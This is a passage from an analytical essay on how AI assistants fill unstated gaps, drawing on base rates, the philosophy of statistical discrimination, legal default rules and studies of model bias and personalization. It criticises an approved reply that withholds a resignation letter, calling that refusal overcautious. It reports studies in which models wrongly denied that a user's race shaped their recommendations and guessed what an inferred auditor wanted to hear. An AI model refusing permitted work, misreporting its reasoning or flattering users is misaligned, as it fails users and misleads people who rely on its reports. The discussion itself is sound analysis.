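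The assistant doesn't need to settle any of this, because "your nurse" is correct whoever the nurse is. "Her" is wrong if the nurse is a man, and no more useful to the patient than "your nurse" if the nurse is a woman. In decision theory, the neutral wording *weakly dominates* the pronoun, meaning that it is at least as good in every case and better in some. This would still be true if 99 percent of nurses were women, since a correct guess gains nothing. Wrong guesses wouldn't be rare either, as the Bureau's figures imply that about 450,000 registered nurses in the United States are men.

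OpenAI applies similar reasoning to facts in general, saying that if the model is unsure of a detail that isn't essential to the reply, it should leave the detail out. In English, a long reply can easily leave out a nurse's gender by using "they", which is less clumsy than repeating "your nurse" in every sentence. This is harder in Spanish, because the usual words for a nurse are *enfermera* for a woman and *enfermero* for a man. A user who writes in Spanish will probably have used one already, but an assistant that translates "my nurse" from English has to pick one, give both or find another phrase, such as the Spanish for "the nursing staff".

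Before relying on a base rate, an assistant should check whether an equally good answer would avoid the guess. Writing the oven temperature as "180°C (350°F)" takes only a few extra characters, and the assistant no longer has to infer the unit from spelling and butter. For the peanut allergy, it can suggest one of the thousands of good dinners without peanuts. This removes one serious risk with almost no effort, but the assistant should still ask about other allergies.

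"Equally good" is the hardest part of the test to meet. A dish with no peanuts, wheat, milk, eggs, meat or fish would be safe for more guests, but six people who eat everything might reasonably prefer something else. Sometimes no neutral answer exists. A caterer needs one date, and a doctor choosing a diagnosis or a dose has to consider which disease is more likely. The assistant then has to use the base rate, look for better evidence or ask.

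### Group statistics about people

The nurse example doesn't address the harder question of whether it is ever acceptable to judge a person by the statistics of a group. Gendler introduces this question with a story about the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been the first black member. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were black, but very few of its members were. Gendler observes that the woman's mistake, whatever it was, does not seem to have been ignoring the base rate.

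But she ignored Franklin's clothes. He wore a suit, and he told her that all the attendants were in uniform. Suppose 95 of every 100 black men in the lobby worked there, and that only one attendant in a hundred was ever out of uniform, while nearly every member wore a suit. By Bayes' rule, a black man in a suit would then be more than 80 percent likely to be a member. Gendler allows that the base rate may have been high enough to make the woman's assumption rational despite the suit. With figures like these, the assumption would not have been rational, and she would have made fewer mistakes by considering his clothes.

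Better use of cues doesn't remove every conflict, because sometimes there are no cues. Gendler argues that people who live in a racially divided society but reject its stereotypes face a dilemma. They can avoid learning how traits are distributed between groups and lose accurate information, or learn it and have to work to control the associations that come with it. In an often-discussed passage, she concludes that it appears "impossible to be both rational and equitable" in such a society. Puddifoot (2019) describes the same apparent conflict, in which people who make the ethical choice to treat everyone alike may judge less accurately because their judgements won't reflect how traits are distributed.

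One reply is that people can avoid the effort of holding stereotypes in check. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (Lassiter and Ballantyne, 2017) points out that a person can store a stereotype without its becoming active, and argues that people can arrange their surroundings to keep it inactive. This part of the dispute applies poorly to software, because an assistant does not tire from holding an association in check. But like a person, an assistant that refuses to use accurate statistics will sometimes guess worse.

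In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) deny that rationality requires the unwelcome guess. In their main example, you read a sound study of 500 men and 500 women who work at universities. Of the women, 30 percent are faculty and 70 percent are administrative assistants, and the proportions are reversed for the men. Later you meet Mary, a new neighbour who is about to start work at the local university. Gendler's view seems to require you to think Mary is 70 percent likely to be an administrative assistant.

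Babic and Johnson King reply that what you should think after reading the study also depends on what you thought before, which rationality only partly determines. They represent this starting view as a number of imaginary earlier meetings. If you start as though you had met one woman of each kind, the study brings your estimate that Mary is faculty to 151 in 502, or 30 percent. If you start as though you had met many female professors, your estimate ends up higher. They argue that the consequences of error, including moral ones, can properly affect how people form and revise these estimates, so being reluctant to assume the worst about Mary needn't be irrational.

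The more data there is, the less freedom this gives. To conclude that Mary is at least as likely to be faculty as not, you would have to start as though you had met at least 200 more female professors than female administrators. That is a lot to presume, since the example stipulates that you had no information at all. If the data covered only ten women, in the same proportions, you would only have to start with four more professors than administrators. The reply therefore works well against small studies and anecdotes, but much less well against data like the official figures on nurses.

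Other philosophers accept the probability but question whether it justifies the belief. In Babic and Johnson King's summary, Rima Basu holds that a morally charged belief needs more evidence than an ordinary one, and Sarah Moss holds that it requires ruling out alternatives to a higher standard. Such views are usually called *moral encroachment*. On Basu's version, 95 percent confidence might justify the belief that the cloakroom is open but not the belief that a man in the lobby works there. On Moss's version, the woman at the club had to rule out the possibility that Franklin was a member, which she couldn't do with a statistic that allows for exceptions.

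Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020), in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations*, objects to treating the matter as settled, but not to holding a high estimate. When many people rely on the same generalisation, their mistakes keep affecting the same individuals, the members of the group who don't fit it. The club's few black members, for example, might face the embarrassing mistake about a coat every month, from one visitor or another.

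Critics of moral encroachment answer that evidence does not become weaker because its conclusion is unwelcome. If 95 percent of the black men in the lobby were attendants, the insult to Franklin did not make that figure less accurate. Some philosophers object to the inference on evidential grounds. In Babic and Johnson King's summary, Georgi Gardiner objects that such statistics may support only a hedged belief ("he probably works here"), but people form a flat one ("he works here"). Jessie Munton objects that people can misjudge how widely a statistic applies. Her objection is close to the reference class problem, since a figure for all the black men in the lobby may not hold for those in suits.

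Critics of moral encroachment seem right that moral stakes don't change the strength of the evidence. But this matters less for an assistant than the long debate suggests. Writing "her" and handing someone a coat check are both actions, and even someone who rejects moral encroachment entirely can accept that possible harm bears on how to act.

### Probability and verdicts

Courts face a stricter form of the same question. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a driver who crashes at night while swerving to avoid a taxi. The driver couldn't see its colour, but 60 percent of the taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than false, and 60 percent meets that standard. Even so, most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay on this evidence alone,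 and it isn't obvious that a 90 percent share would justify it.

Thomson argues that a verdict needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If all has gone well, a witness who reports a red taxi does so because the taxi was red. But Red Cab's share of the town's taxis would have been the same whichever company's driver caused the crash. Likewise, the share of women among nurses would be practically the same if this patient's nurse were a man. If the user had written "she told me not to eat", the pronoun would be evidence about this particular nurse.

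A causal connection isn't enough. Gendler notes that the fighter plane puzzle is a version of an older one that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky posed about taxis. With the same numbers, when a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says a taxi came from the smaller company, the chance that the witness is correct is only 41 percent. The testimony is the kind of evidence Thomson asks for, but it is still probably false. A fair verdict therefore seems to require both evidence about the particular event and a high probability once the base rate is taken into account.

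### Guesses that someone can correct

Most of these objections barely apply when an assistant guesses which temperature scale an oven uses. A wrong guess insults nobody, so there is no moral reason to demand extra evidence, and a cook doesn't need the kind of proof that would justify a verdict before accepting a suggestion. It matters more whether the cook can spot a mistake. Someone whose Celsius oven stops at 250 will be puzzled by a recipe that says "350", but someone with a Fahrenheit oven may follow a recipe that says "180" and undercook the chicken. Writing the unit after the number makes both mistakes easier to catch.

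The problems with accuracy and with the choice of group apply to assumptions about ovens as much as to assumptions about people. Bolinger's point about repeated errors also applies, in a milder form, since the British student in Chicago may get the wrong temperature every time. One correction can prevent further errors if the assistant remembers it.

The nurse is an intermediate case. The patient can correct "her", but the nurse never sees the reply, and the assistant would make the same assumption about every male nurse whose patients consulted it. Each instance does little harm, but neutral wording has no drawback, so even a little harm is reason enough to avoid the pronoun. The case is different when a model adjusts its answer to the user's apparent identity, because the user sees the answer but may not know what shaped it.

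Suppose a landlord gives an assistant the names of two applicants and asks which is more likely to miss the rent. The names may suggest an ethnic group, and the assistant may know of some difference in average income between groups. The landlord doesn't know enough to correct a wrong guess, and the applicants, who could correct it, will never see it. One of them may lose a home because of it. Judging the applicants by ethnic group is also an arbitrary choice, the errors will keep falling on the same people, and none of the evidence concerns what either applicant has done. The assistant should decline to rank the two by name and tell the landlord what would be relevant, such as each applicant's record of paying rent.

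## What most people would want

An assistant can use a base rate to infer what is probably true of a user, such as which kind of oven they have. When a request leaves open what the user wants, the simplest guess is whatever most people would choose.

Courts have long made this kind of guess about contracts. Two companies that agree on a sale rarely write down every term, and if they later dispute a term they left out, a court has to supply it. Most of the rules courts use for this are defaults, which apply only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024), parties leave most of these rules in place most of the time, so a bad default affects many contracts.

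### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) distinguishes two ways of choosing a default. One is the *majoritarian default*, which gives most parties the term they would have chosen if they had discussed it. Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, gives the example of a contract that doesn't say when the buyer must pay, in which case payment is due on delivery. Courts apply this term because most parties would want it, without claiming that these parties meant it. Most buyers and sellers save the effort of writing the term, and the few who want payment in advance can say so.

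A *penalty default* is a term that at least one party dislikes. To avoid it, that party has to say what it wants, which reveals information to the other party or to the court. Ayres and Gertner point to American law on sales of goods. If a contract omits the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but if it omits the quantity, the court generally won't enforce it. The default quantity is in effect zero, which nobody who made a contract would have wanted. The parties can write down a number far more easily than a court can reconstruct one later.

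Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. They read the rule as penalising customers who have an unusual amount at stake and don't say so. A miller who wants to recover such losses must warn the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

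Lawyers still disagree about how common penalty default rules are. In a symposium that included *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, Eric Posner argued that contract law has none, and Ayres replied that it does have them and should.

An assistant could use either kind of default. If a user asks it to order wine for a dinner without giving a budget, the majoritarian default is to buy a few bottles at an ordinary price. A penalty default would set the budget at zero, so the assistant would fill the basket but pay for nothing until the user named a limit.

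Assistants need penalty defaults less than courts do. A court sees the contract only after the dispute has begun, so it can't ask the parties beforehand what they want. An unattractive default is one of its few ways to get future parties to state their terms. An assistant in a conversation can ask the user. The penalty is more useful when a question might go unanswered, as when the reply feeds into another program. The assistant can then leave a setting blank so that the program won't start until the developer fills it in.

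A penalty also fails if the person doesn't notice it. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Bar-Gill & Ben-Shahar Paper* reproduces an abstract in which Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar warn that consumers, unlike companies, know little about the defaults in their contracts or how these fit their preferences. Consumers may therefore not opt out of bad defaults on technical matters. If an assistant rounded a household budget oddly, hoping the user would specify a better rule, most users would probably end up with oddly rounded figures.

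### Estimating a preference or drawing it out

Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, applies the same distinction to unclear statutes. *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002) argues that a court should ordinarily choose the reading expected to leave the least dissatisfaction among the political preferences that could have become law. Sometimes it should instead choose a reading that lawmakers probably dislike, so that they pass a clearer statute. The companion article, *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002), limits this to cases where lawmakers are so much more likely to respond to the disliked reading that the difference outweighs the court's weak estimate of what they want.

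His book gives the example of *Hamdan*, in which the US Supreme Court read the law in favour of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. The detainees had no political influence, so Congress was likely to override the decision. It did, and the override made clear what Congress wanted.

A default that most people don't want can still leave fewer of them with the wrong version, if those who dislike it are more likely to ask for a change. Suppose 60 percent of cooks want detailed instructions and 40 percent want brief ones. Cooks who get too little detail ask for more nine times in ten, while cooks who get too much ask for less only one time in five. A detailed default leaves 32 percent of cooks with the wrong version (four-fifths of the 40 percent), while a brief default leaves only 6 percent (a tenth of the 60 percent).

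But 54 percent of cooks have to ask for more under the brief default, while 8 percent have to ask for less under the detailed one. Once this effort is counted, the brief default is better only if asking is less than about 57 percent as much trouble for a cook as getting the wrong version. Ayres and Gertner argue more generally that the term a minority prefers can be the better default if the majority is more likely than the minority to contract around a default it doesn't want. Ayres later described this as one of several reasons to depart from the simple majoritarian approach.

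### When a minority has more to lose

A majority default, like a base rate, ignores how much the choice matters to each person. Suppose an assistant is choosing between a cake recipe with nuts and one without. Of the people who will eat the cake, 98 percent prefer nuts and would lose 1 unit of enjoyment without them. The other 2 percent are allergic and would lose 1,000 units from eating them.

| Default | Who loses | Average loss per person |
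|---|---|---|
| Leave nuts out | 98 percent lose 1 unit | 0.98 |
| Include nuts | 2 percent lose 1,000 units | 20 |

The majority's choice is about twenty times worse. In general, if a share q of people lose M under the majority's choice and everyone else loses m under the minority's, the minority's choice is the better default whenever

qM > (1 − q)m.

With q at 2 percent, this holds once the minority's loss is more than 49 times the majority's.

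A note saying that the cake contains nuts would help, but if it protects nine in ten of the allergic people, the average loss is still 2 units. Including nuts becomes the better default only if the note protects more than 95 percent of the allergic people. Leaving nuts out is also easier to correct, since anyone who misses them can scatter some on top.

For most gaps, the losses from a wrong guess are closer in size. Getting a traybake instead of a stew is about as bad for a cook as the reverse, so the assistant can choose the dish more people would want. The choice is harder when the losses are difficult to compare. Some guests have a religious objection to wine in a sauce, while others would find the sauce a little flat without it. Most people would agree that the religious objection is more serious, but few would say by how much.

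Current models may not be good at judging how strongly people feel. *Whose Norms?* (2026) studied how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences of different strengths. On average, models allowed the preference in 24.4 percent of cases when it was a minor matter of convenience and in 23.5 percent when it was strong. Models differed, however, and Qwen, for example, allowed preferences about health, diet or safety more often than ones about convenience. These preferences had all been stated, but an assistant choosing a default has to consider ones that nobody has mentioned.

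Even if every mistake were equally serious, the most popular option might not be the best default. In his book, Elhauge imagines a statute with three plausible readings. The right-wing reading has a 40 percent chance of matching what lawmakers want, the left-wing one 35 percent and the moderate one 25 percent. He concludes that the court should choose the moderate reading, although it is the least likely to match.

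Suppose 40 percent of cooks want their curry hot, 35 percent want it mild and 25 percent want it medium. If we count the steps between the curry and what each cook wants, a hot curry is off by an average of 0.95 steps (0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1), a mild one by 1.05 and a medium one by 0.75. On this scale, medium is the best default unless more than half the cooks want hot or more than half want mild, which matches the 50 percent threshold that Elhauge gives for statutes. The result depends on medium lying between the other two, so it wouldn't apply to a choice between a curry and a pizza, where a mixture would satisfy neither group.

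### When popular features don't combine

Most answers involve several choices, and the majority's view on each may add up to something that nobody wants. Suppose three users are planning a dinner around a main course, and each wants two extras:

| | Soup | Pudding | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | yes | yes | no |
| Second user | yes | no | yes |
| Third user | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

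Suppose three people each want two courses, and that two of them want soup, two want pudding and two want cheese. An assistant that followed the majority on each course would serve all three courses, more than any of them wanted. Voting theorists call this the paradox of multiple elections because it can also happen when people vote separately on several proposals.

How bad this is depends on whether the choices affect one another. If an unwanted cheese board is just a small waste, the majority menu works quite well. It gets one item wrong for each user, three in total, while any one user's preferred menu gets nothing wrong for that user but two items wrong for each of the others, four in total. If the users care mainly about the size of the meal, the majority menu is wrong for all three, and the assistant would do better to pick any one of their menus.

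Comparing whole dinners instead of separate features solves this problem. It takes more information, since three yes-or-no choices allow eight combinations and ten allow 1,024. Training in which people choose the complete reply they prefer from several compares whole answers. A company that writes separate rules for length, tone, format and level of detail has to check that typical users would like the combination.

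### Whose majority?

OpenAI's rule about the average, reasonable person includes no method for finding out what that person wants. Contract law has had a similar problem. Schwartz and Scott argue that the people who drafted default rules for American commerce couldn't get the local knowledge that efficient rules require. The drafters instead supplied broad standards and left the courts to apply them.

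A model has a default even if nobody chose it, and researchers can check whom it suits. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer questions that gave no information about the user. For each of several attributes, such as age, income and culture, they used up to 1,000 questions where that attribute mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. The answers suited people in Western cultures better than people in other cultures, people on middle and high incomes better than poorer people, and young and middle-aged adults better than children or the old. They also suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts.

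A model made these ratings. On 75 questions, their correlation with human ratings was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for economic background, so the finding about income is the weakest of the three.

The same study shows why simply counting which answer people prefer can mislead. When model judges compared default answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash without knowing anything about the user, they preferred Gemini's by 53 percent to 39. When they were told who was asking and what that person needed, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54 percent to 46. Human judges favoured Gemini's default answers by about ten points with or without this context, but they agreed with one another slightly more often when they had it.

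Stronger evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four possible replies to each. The replies differed in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed individual freedom or security. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" could get a reply about the support of their faith or one that doesn't mention religion.

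People's scores varied widely within every country but clustered around the balanced replies. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, individualist corner, and only 41 percent of people scored as far in that direction as the lowest model scores. By this measure, the models' default doesn't match the majority, and a model that aimed for the typical person would give more balanced answers. The models' answers were less secular and individualist in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

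This narrowness makes the problem harder to correct, because companies often train models on people's choices between several replies, and people can't choose a reply they never see. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, the models produced no traditional reply, or no security-minded one, among four attempts. Asking a model for four replies reflecting diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15 to 60 percent.

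More recent models show a similar pattern on opinion surveys. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, questions about values from the European Social Survey and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people and of people in more Western countries. A person's country predicted how closely the models' answers matched theirs about as well as 15 personal characteristics combined, and using both predicted it much better than using either alone. A default based on what most people in a country think would therefore still fit some groups there worse than others.

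The overall scores can mislead because they measure the distance between a person's answer and the model's on the scale, so a model can score fairly well by always answering near the middle. The differences between groups are more informative. All the questions were in English, which may have pulled the answers towards English-speaking countries. Opinions about society are also only indirect evidence of everyday preferences, such as what people want for dinner.

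A model's default may partly reflect a guess about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) took 30 highly partisan questions from American opinion surveys and had models predict which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about the person, the models named the answer typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time on average and the answer typical of Republicans 11 percent. This is badly wrong as a picture of the American public, but it might be a reasonable guess about the sort of person who puts survey questions to a chatbot. A model's report of what the person wants to hear may not explain the answer it gives, however.

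The default also includes an assumed location. *LUCid* (2026) found that when models knew nothing about the user, most of their answers to location-dependent questions assumed a Western setting, without mentioning the missing information or asking for it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines the related tendency to assume one country's law.

Developers also cannot safely ask a model what most people think. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted how survey respondents would answer. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted much more scepticism than respondents expressed.

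A method can get better at predicting individuals while getting worse at describing the group. If each of 100 people is 70 percent likely to want pudding, the best guess for each is yes. That guess will be right about 70 times, but it makes the group look unanimous and hides the 30 or so people who would be disappointed by a default based on what the majority wants.

### The case for a predictable default

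A default that suits only some people can still be useful if everyone knows what it is. Suppose an assistant always suggests medium-hot dishes. The 30 percent of users who want something else learn to say so, which takes them five seconds, an average of 1.5 seconds across all users. A second assistant guesses each user's taste and is right nine times in ten, but nobody can predict what it will suggest. Every user takes three seconds to check, and one in ten takes another thirty to ask for a change, so the average is six seconds. The first assistant is therefore faster to use, even though it is wrong more often. If the second were right 99 times in 100 and users stopped checking, its average would fall to 0.3 seconds, and guessing would be faster.

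Lawyers have argued about this trade-off for decades. *A Relational Theory of Default Rules for Commercial Contracts* (Scott, 1990) describes how scholars including Ayres and Gertner challenged the general rules that courts were using by arguing for more complex and particular defaults. Elhauge's book, by contrast, defends rules that make judges decide alike when nobody can tell what lawmakers want. Such rules reduce uncertainty, though they may not make the judges' errors smaller. The need to reduce uncertainty also limits how far an assistant should tailor its defaults to one person.

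The argument works only if the default is stable, because a user can't learn a default that changes from one request to the next. Some models' defaults do change. When Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 percent of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 54 percent and DeepSeek V4 on only 15 percent. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* warns that the effects of a prompt may also change from one version of a model to the next, even under the same name.

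Predictability also helps regular users more than new ones. Users learn a default by getting an answer they didn't want, unless the company publishes its defaults and they read them. That is acceptable when a curry recipe turns out too mild, but not when a cake recipe includes nuts and someone eating it is allergic.

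## What this user seems to want

A default of medium spice is little help to a cook who loves very hot food, even if it suits most people. If the assistant has evidence of this cook's taste, such as a remark last week or a long run of requests for Sichuan dishes, it can infer a preference and use that instead of the default. How far it should trust the inference depends on where the evidence came from.

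### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe and doesn't say whether it may contain meat. The table lists the evidence the assistant might use to decide, starting with what usually deserves the most weight.

| Evidence | Example | How directly it bears on the choice | How it goes stale | Would the user expect its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier instruction in the conversation | "No meat this week" | It settles the choice | The user changes the subject or their mind | Yes |
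| Saved preference | A stored note that the user is vegetarian | It states a general wish, which may not cover this dinner | The user changes but the note doesn't | Usually, for similar tasks |
| Past behaviour | Five requests for lentil recipes | It shows what the user chose, but not why | The reason for the choices ends | Sometimes |
| Writing style | Spelling, slang or dialect | It suggests who the user is, and only indirectly what they want | Slowly, but the guess may be wrong from the start | Rarely, beyond language and units |
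| Apparent group membership | A mention of a temple or a festival | It needs a guess about the group and another about its members | Groups change, and people leave them | Rarely, unless the user raises it |

Even an instruction can stop applying during a conversation. OpenAI tells its models that when two instructions conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, taking into account the time between messages. But ChatGPT drops the older parts of very long conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. A cook who wrote "no meat" two hundred messages ago may reasonably expect the instruction to still apply.

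*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now save their users' preferences and other facts from earlier conversations, and that many systems paste these notes into the model's instructions at the start of each new one. A note that the user is vegetarian is good evidence about a dinner for one, but weaker evidence about a dinner for six, because it doesn't cover the guests. The note may also be two years old. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that most tests of long-term memory treat stored information as permanently valid, although users update, correct and withdraw what they have told an assistant. Storing the date with each note would help an assistant decide whether to check it, and it has more reason to check an old note about a diet than one about an allergy.

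Behaviour is harder to interpret than a statement. Someone who asks for five lentil recipes may be vegetarian, short of money, or cooking for a visiting vegetarian daughter. But recent behaviour can outweigh an old note. If the note describes the user as vegetarian but they asked for three roast chicken recipes last month, the assistant should doubt the note and either ask or state its assumption.

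Writing style and apparent group membership are weaker evidence of what a user wants, because the assistant has to guess both whether the user belongs to a group and whether they share its preference. Suppose 70 percent of the people in some group want a vegetarian dinner, compared with 50 percent of everyone else, and the user's writing makes it 80 percent likely that they belong to the group. If the writing contains no other evidence about dinner, the chance that this user wants a vegetarian one is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66 percent. A single remark about food would usually be better evidence. The moral objections to judging people by group statistics also apply, whatever the percentage.

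### Defaults fitted to the person

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), the law professors Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz argue that large collections of personal data make it practical to tailor legal default rules to each person. When someone dies without a will, for example, the law could divide the estate as that person would probably have wanted, instead of applying one formula to everybody.

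One proposal for finding out what people would want is to give a small group, called "guinea pigs", plenty of information about the possible terms and plenty of time to choose. Everyone else would get, by default, the terms chosen by guinea pigs with a similar personality, background and behaviour. This deals with a weakness of ordinary behavioural data, which mostly records what people accepted without thinking.

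The case for tailoring is strongest when people differ and the prediction is good. Let m be the share of users whom the best common default suits, and a the share for whom a personal prediction would be right. Let L be the loss from a wrong default, and k the extra effort that a tailored default requires of each user, such as checking what the assistant has guessed. Tailoring is better when

(a − m)L > k.

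Suppose 60 percent of cooks want a quick recipe and 40 percent would rather spend longer on a better dish. A wrong choice wastes two minutes, and the assistant can take three seconds to check which kind a cook probably wants, predicting correctly for 80 percent of them. Following the prediction instead of always giving a quick recipe then saves each cook about 21 seconds on average. If 95 percent of cooks wanted a quick recipe, following the prediction would waste time, because always giving a quick recipe would be right more often.

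Using the prediction also changes who gets the wrong recipe, which the average doesn't show. If the prediction is equally accurate for both kinds of cook, then out of 100 cooks, 32 go from getting the wrong recipe to getting the right one, and 12 go from right to wrong. Those 12 want what most people want, but something in their history made them look unusual.

Porat and Strahilevitz themselves discuss several drawbacks, including loss of privacy, stereotyping and strategic behaviour by people who want a better default. Privacy is a problem for assistants even when nobody steals the data, because people usually share a fact for a particular purpose. A user who mentions coeliac disease to get safe recipes would not want the condition to appear in a job application. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember, warns that a correct prediction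 of someone's preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose information about them.

Tailoring also makes an assistant less predictable. Two people who type the same words get different recipes, so one person's advice on how to phrase a request may not work for another. The user may not know which remark from months ago changed the answer. An assistant can reduce this problem by naming the evidence it relied on, as in "I've kept this vegetarian, like your recent recipes", which also lets the user correct a wrong assumption.

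Another objection to tailoring is that it can hold people to their past choices. If an assistant sees five lentil recipes and then suggests only lentils, the user will probably accept some of them. Once the user has accepted five, the record includes ten lentil dinners, but five of them are evidence only of what the assistant suggested. A user who is tired of lentils can say so, but may not think to if they never see an alternative. The assistant should therefore give more weight to choices the user made between real alternatives, and occasionally suggest something outside the pattern.

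None of these objections rules out tailoring. They are strongest against inferences the user can't see and weakest against a preference the user stated for this kind of task.

### The resignation letter

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example in which the assistant has strong evidence of what the user wants but uses it in a debatable way. A user who is fed up with their job says they are quitting tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter that is professional but makes clear they are tired of missing out on promotions. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user once described saving for a new home and having a stable income as a top priority, warns that quitting without other income could delay the down payment, and suggests some alternatives to consider first. It does not write the letter. The bad reply is a well-written letter, but OpenAI objects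 that it "Complies without considering the user's larger ambitions".

The rule behind the example is only a guideline. In most situations the model should simply help. If the conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee and says the aim is never to persuade.

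There is a good case for mentioning the house. The user called this goal a top priority, so the assistant isn't guessing at their values. Resigning is hard to undo, and people who write in anger at the end of a bad day sometimes forget what they wanted the week before. If the interruption takes half a minute and a rash resignation would set the user back three months' work, or roughly 30,000 minutes, the interruption is worthwhile even if only one in 60,000 prevents a rash resignation. Mentioning the house also shows the user which goal the assistant is relying on, so they can object. If the assistant quietly wrote a milder letter to keep their options open, it would be acting on the same saved goal without giving them that chance.

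One objection to the approved reply is that the request leaves little open. The user said what they wanted, when they were leaving and what tone to take. The assistant uses the saved goal to question the request rather than to fill a gap in it, and that requires better evidence. Since the note was saved, the user may have bought the home, given up on it or found another job. Even if the goal is current, leaving an employer that keeps passing them over might be the best way to afford a house. The user may also be unpleasantly surprised by a remark about mortgages in a conversation about work.

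The calculation above supports warning the user, but not withholding the letter. A draft commits the user to nothing until they send it. An assistant could put two sentences about the house above a finished draft, which would still warn someone acting rashly and would save someone who had thought it through from asking twice. OpenAI's general advice to attempt a task while raising a concern supports this approach. In defence of the approved reply, someone angry enough may skip the warning and send the draft, and having to ask again gives them time to cool down. That might justify a pause before an assistant sends the letter on the user's behalf, but it seems too weak a reason to refuse a draft to an adult who could write one in ten minutes.

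### When the user's identity changes the answer

The user had at least stated the saved goal. Models also respond to signs of who the user is, and researchers have measured how much.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven chatbots to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They generated about 120,000 requests. In some, the user gave no sign of their race. In others, the user stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black") or hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning something that people associate with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers then used official statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race at the recommended places.

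Stating the user's race had a large effect for every group except white users. Mentioning activities and organisations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The wording of the recommendations also changed. When the requests differed only in dialect and every user had the same transport needs, the models tended to mention buses and the subway to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and access by car to Asian users.

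The researchers also asked each chatbot whether the user's race influenced its recommendations. When a user who wasn't white stated their race, the models usually said yes, though less reliably for Asian users asking about universities. When the request only hinted at race, they said yes in at most 7.7 percent of cases. These denials were often wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5 percent Black when it had no information about the user's race. For Black users, the average was 36.5 percent when it acknowledged the influence of race, and still 17.1 percent when it denied it. Some comparisons showed no such gap, and GPT-4o Mini recommended universities that were on average 11.2 percent Black both when it denied using a Black user's race and when it had no information about race.

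The same recommendation can be reasonable in one case and not in another. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is asking the model to consider it, and may be glad to hear about historically Black colleges. One who mentions volunteering probably expects the model to count it as experience. Ignoring identity doesn't produce a neutral answer. Kantharuban and colleagues found that users who gave no sign of their race got recommendations close to those for white users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that fitted them equally well.

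In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In each conversation, the user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations covered topics that fitted a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on a model's internal activity to detect which group the model associated with the user.

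When users didn't state their race but discussed stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with Gemma, up from 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. When users asked directly, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a model what it assumed would therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

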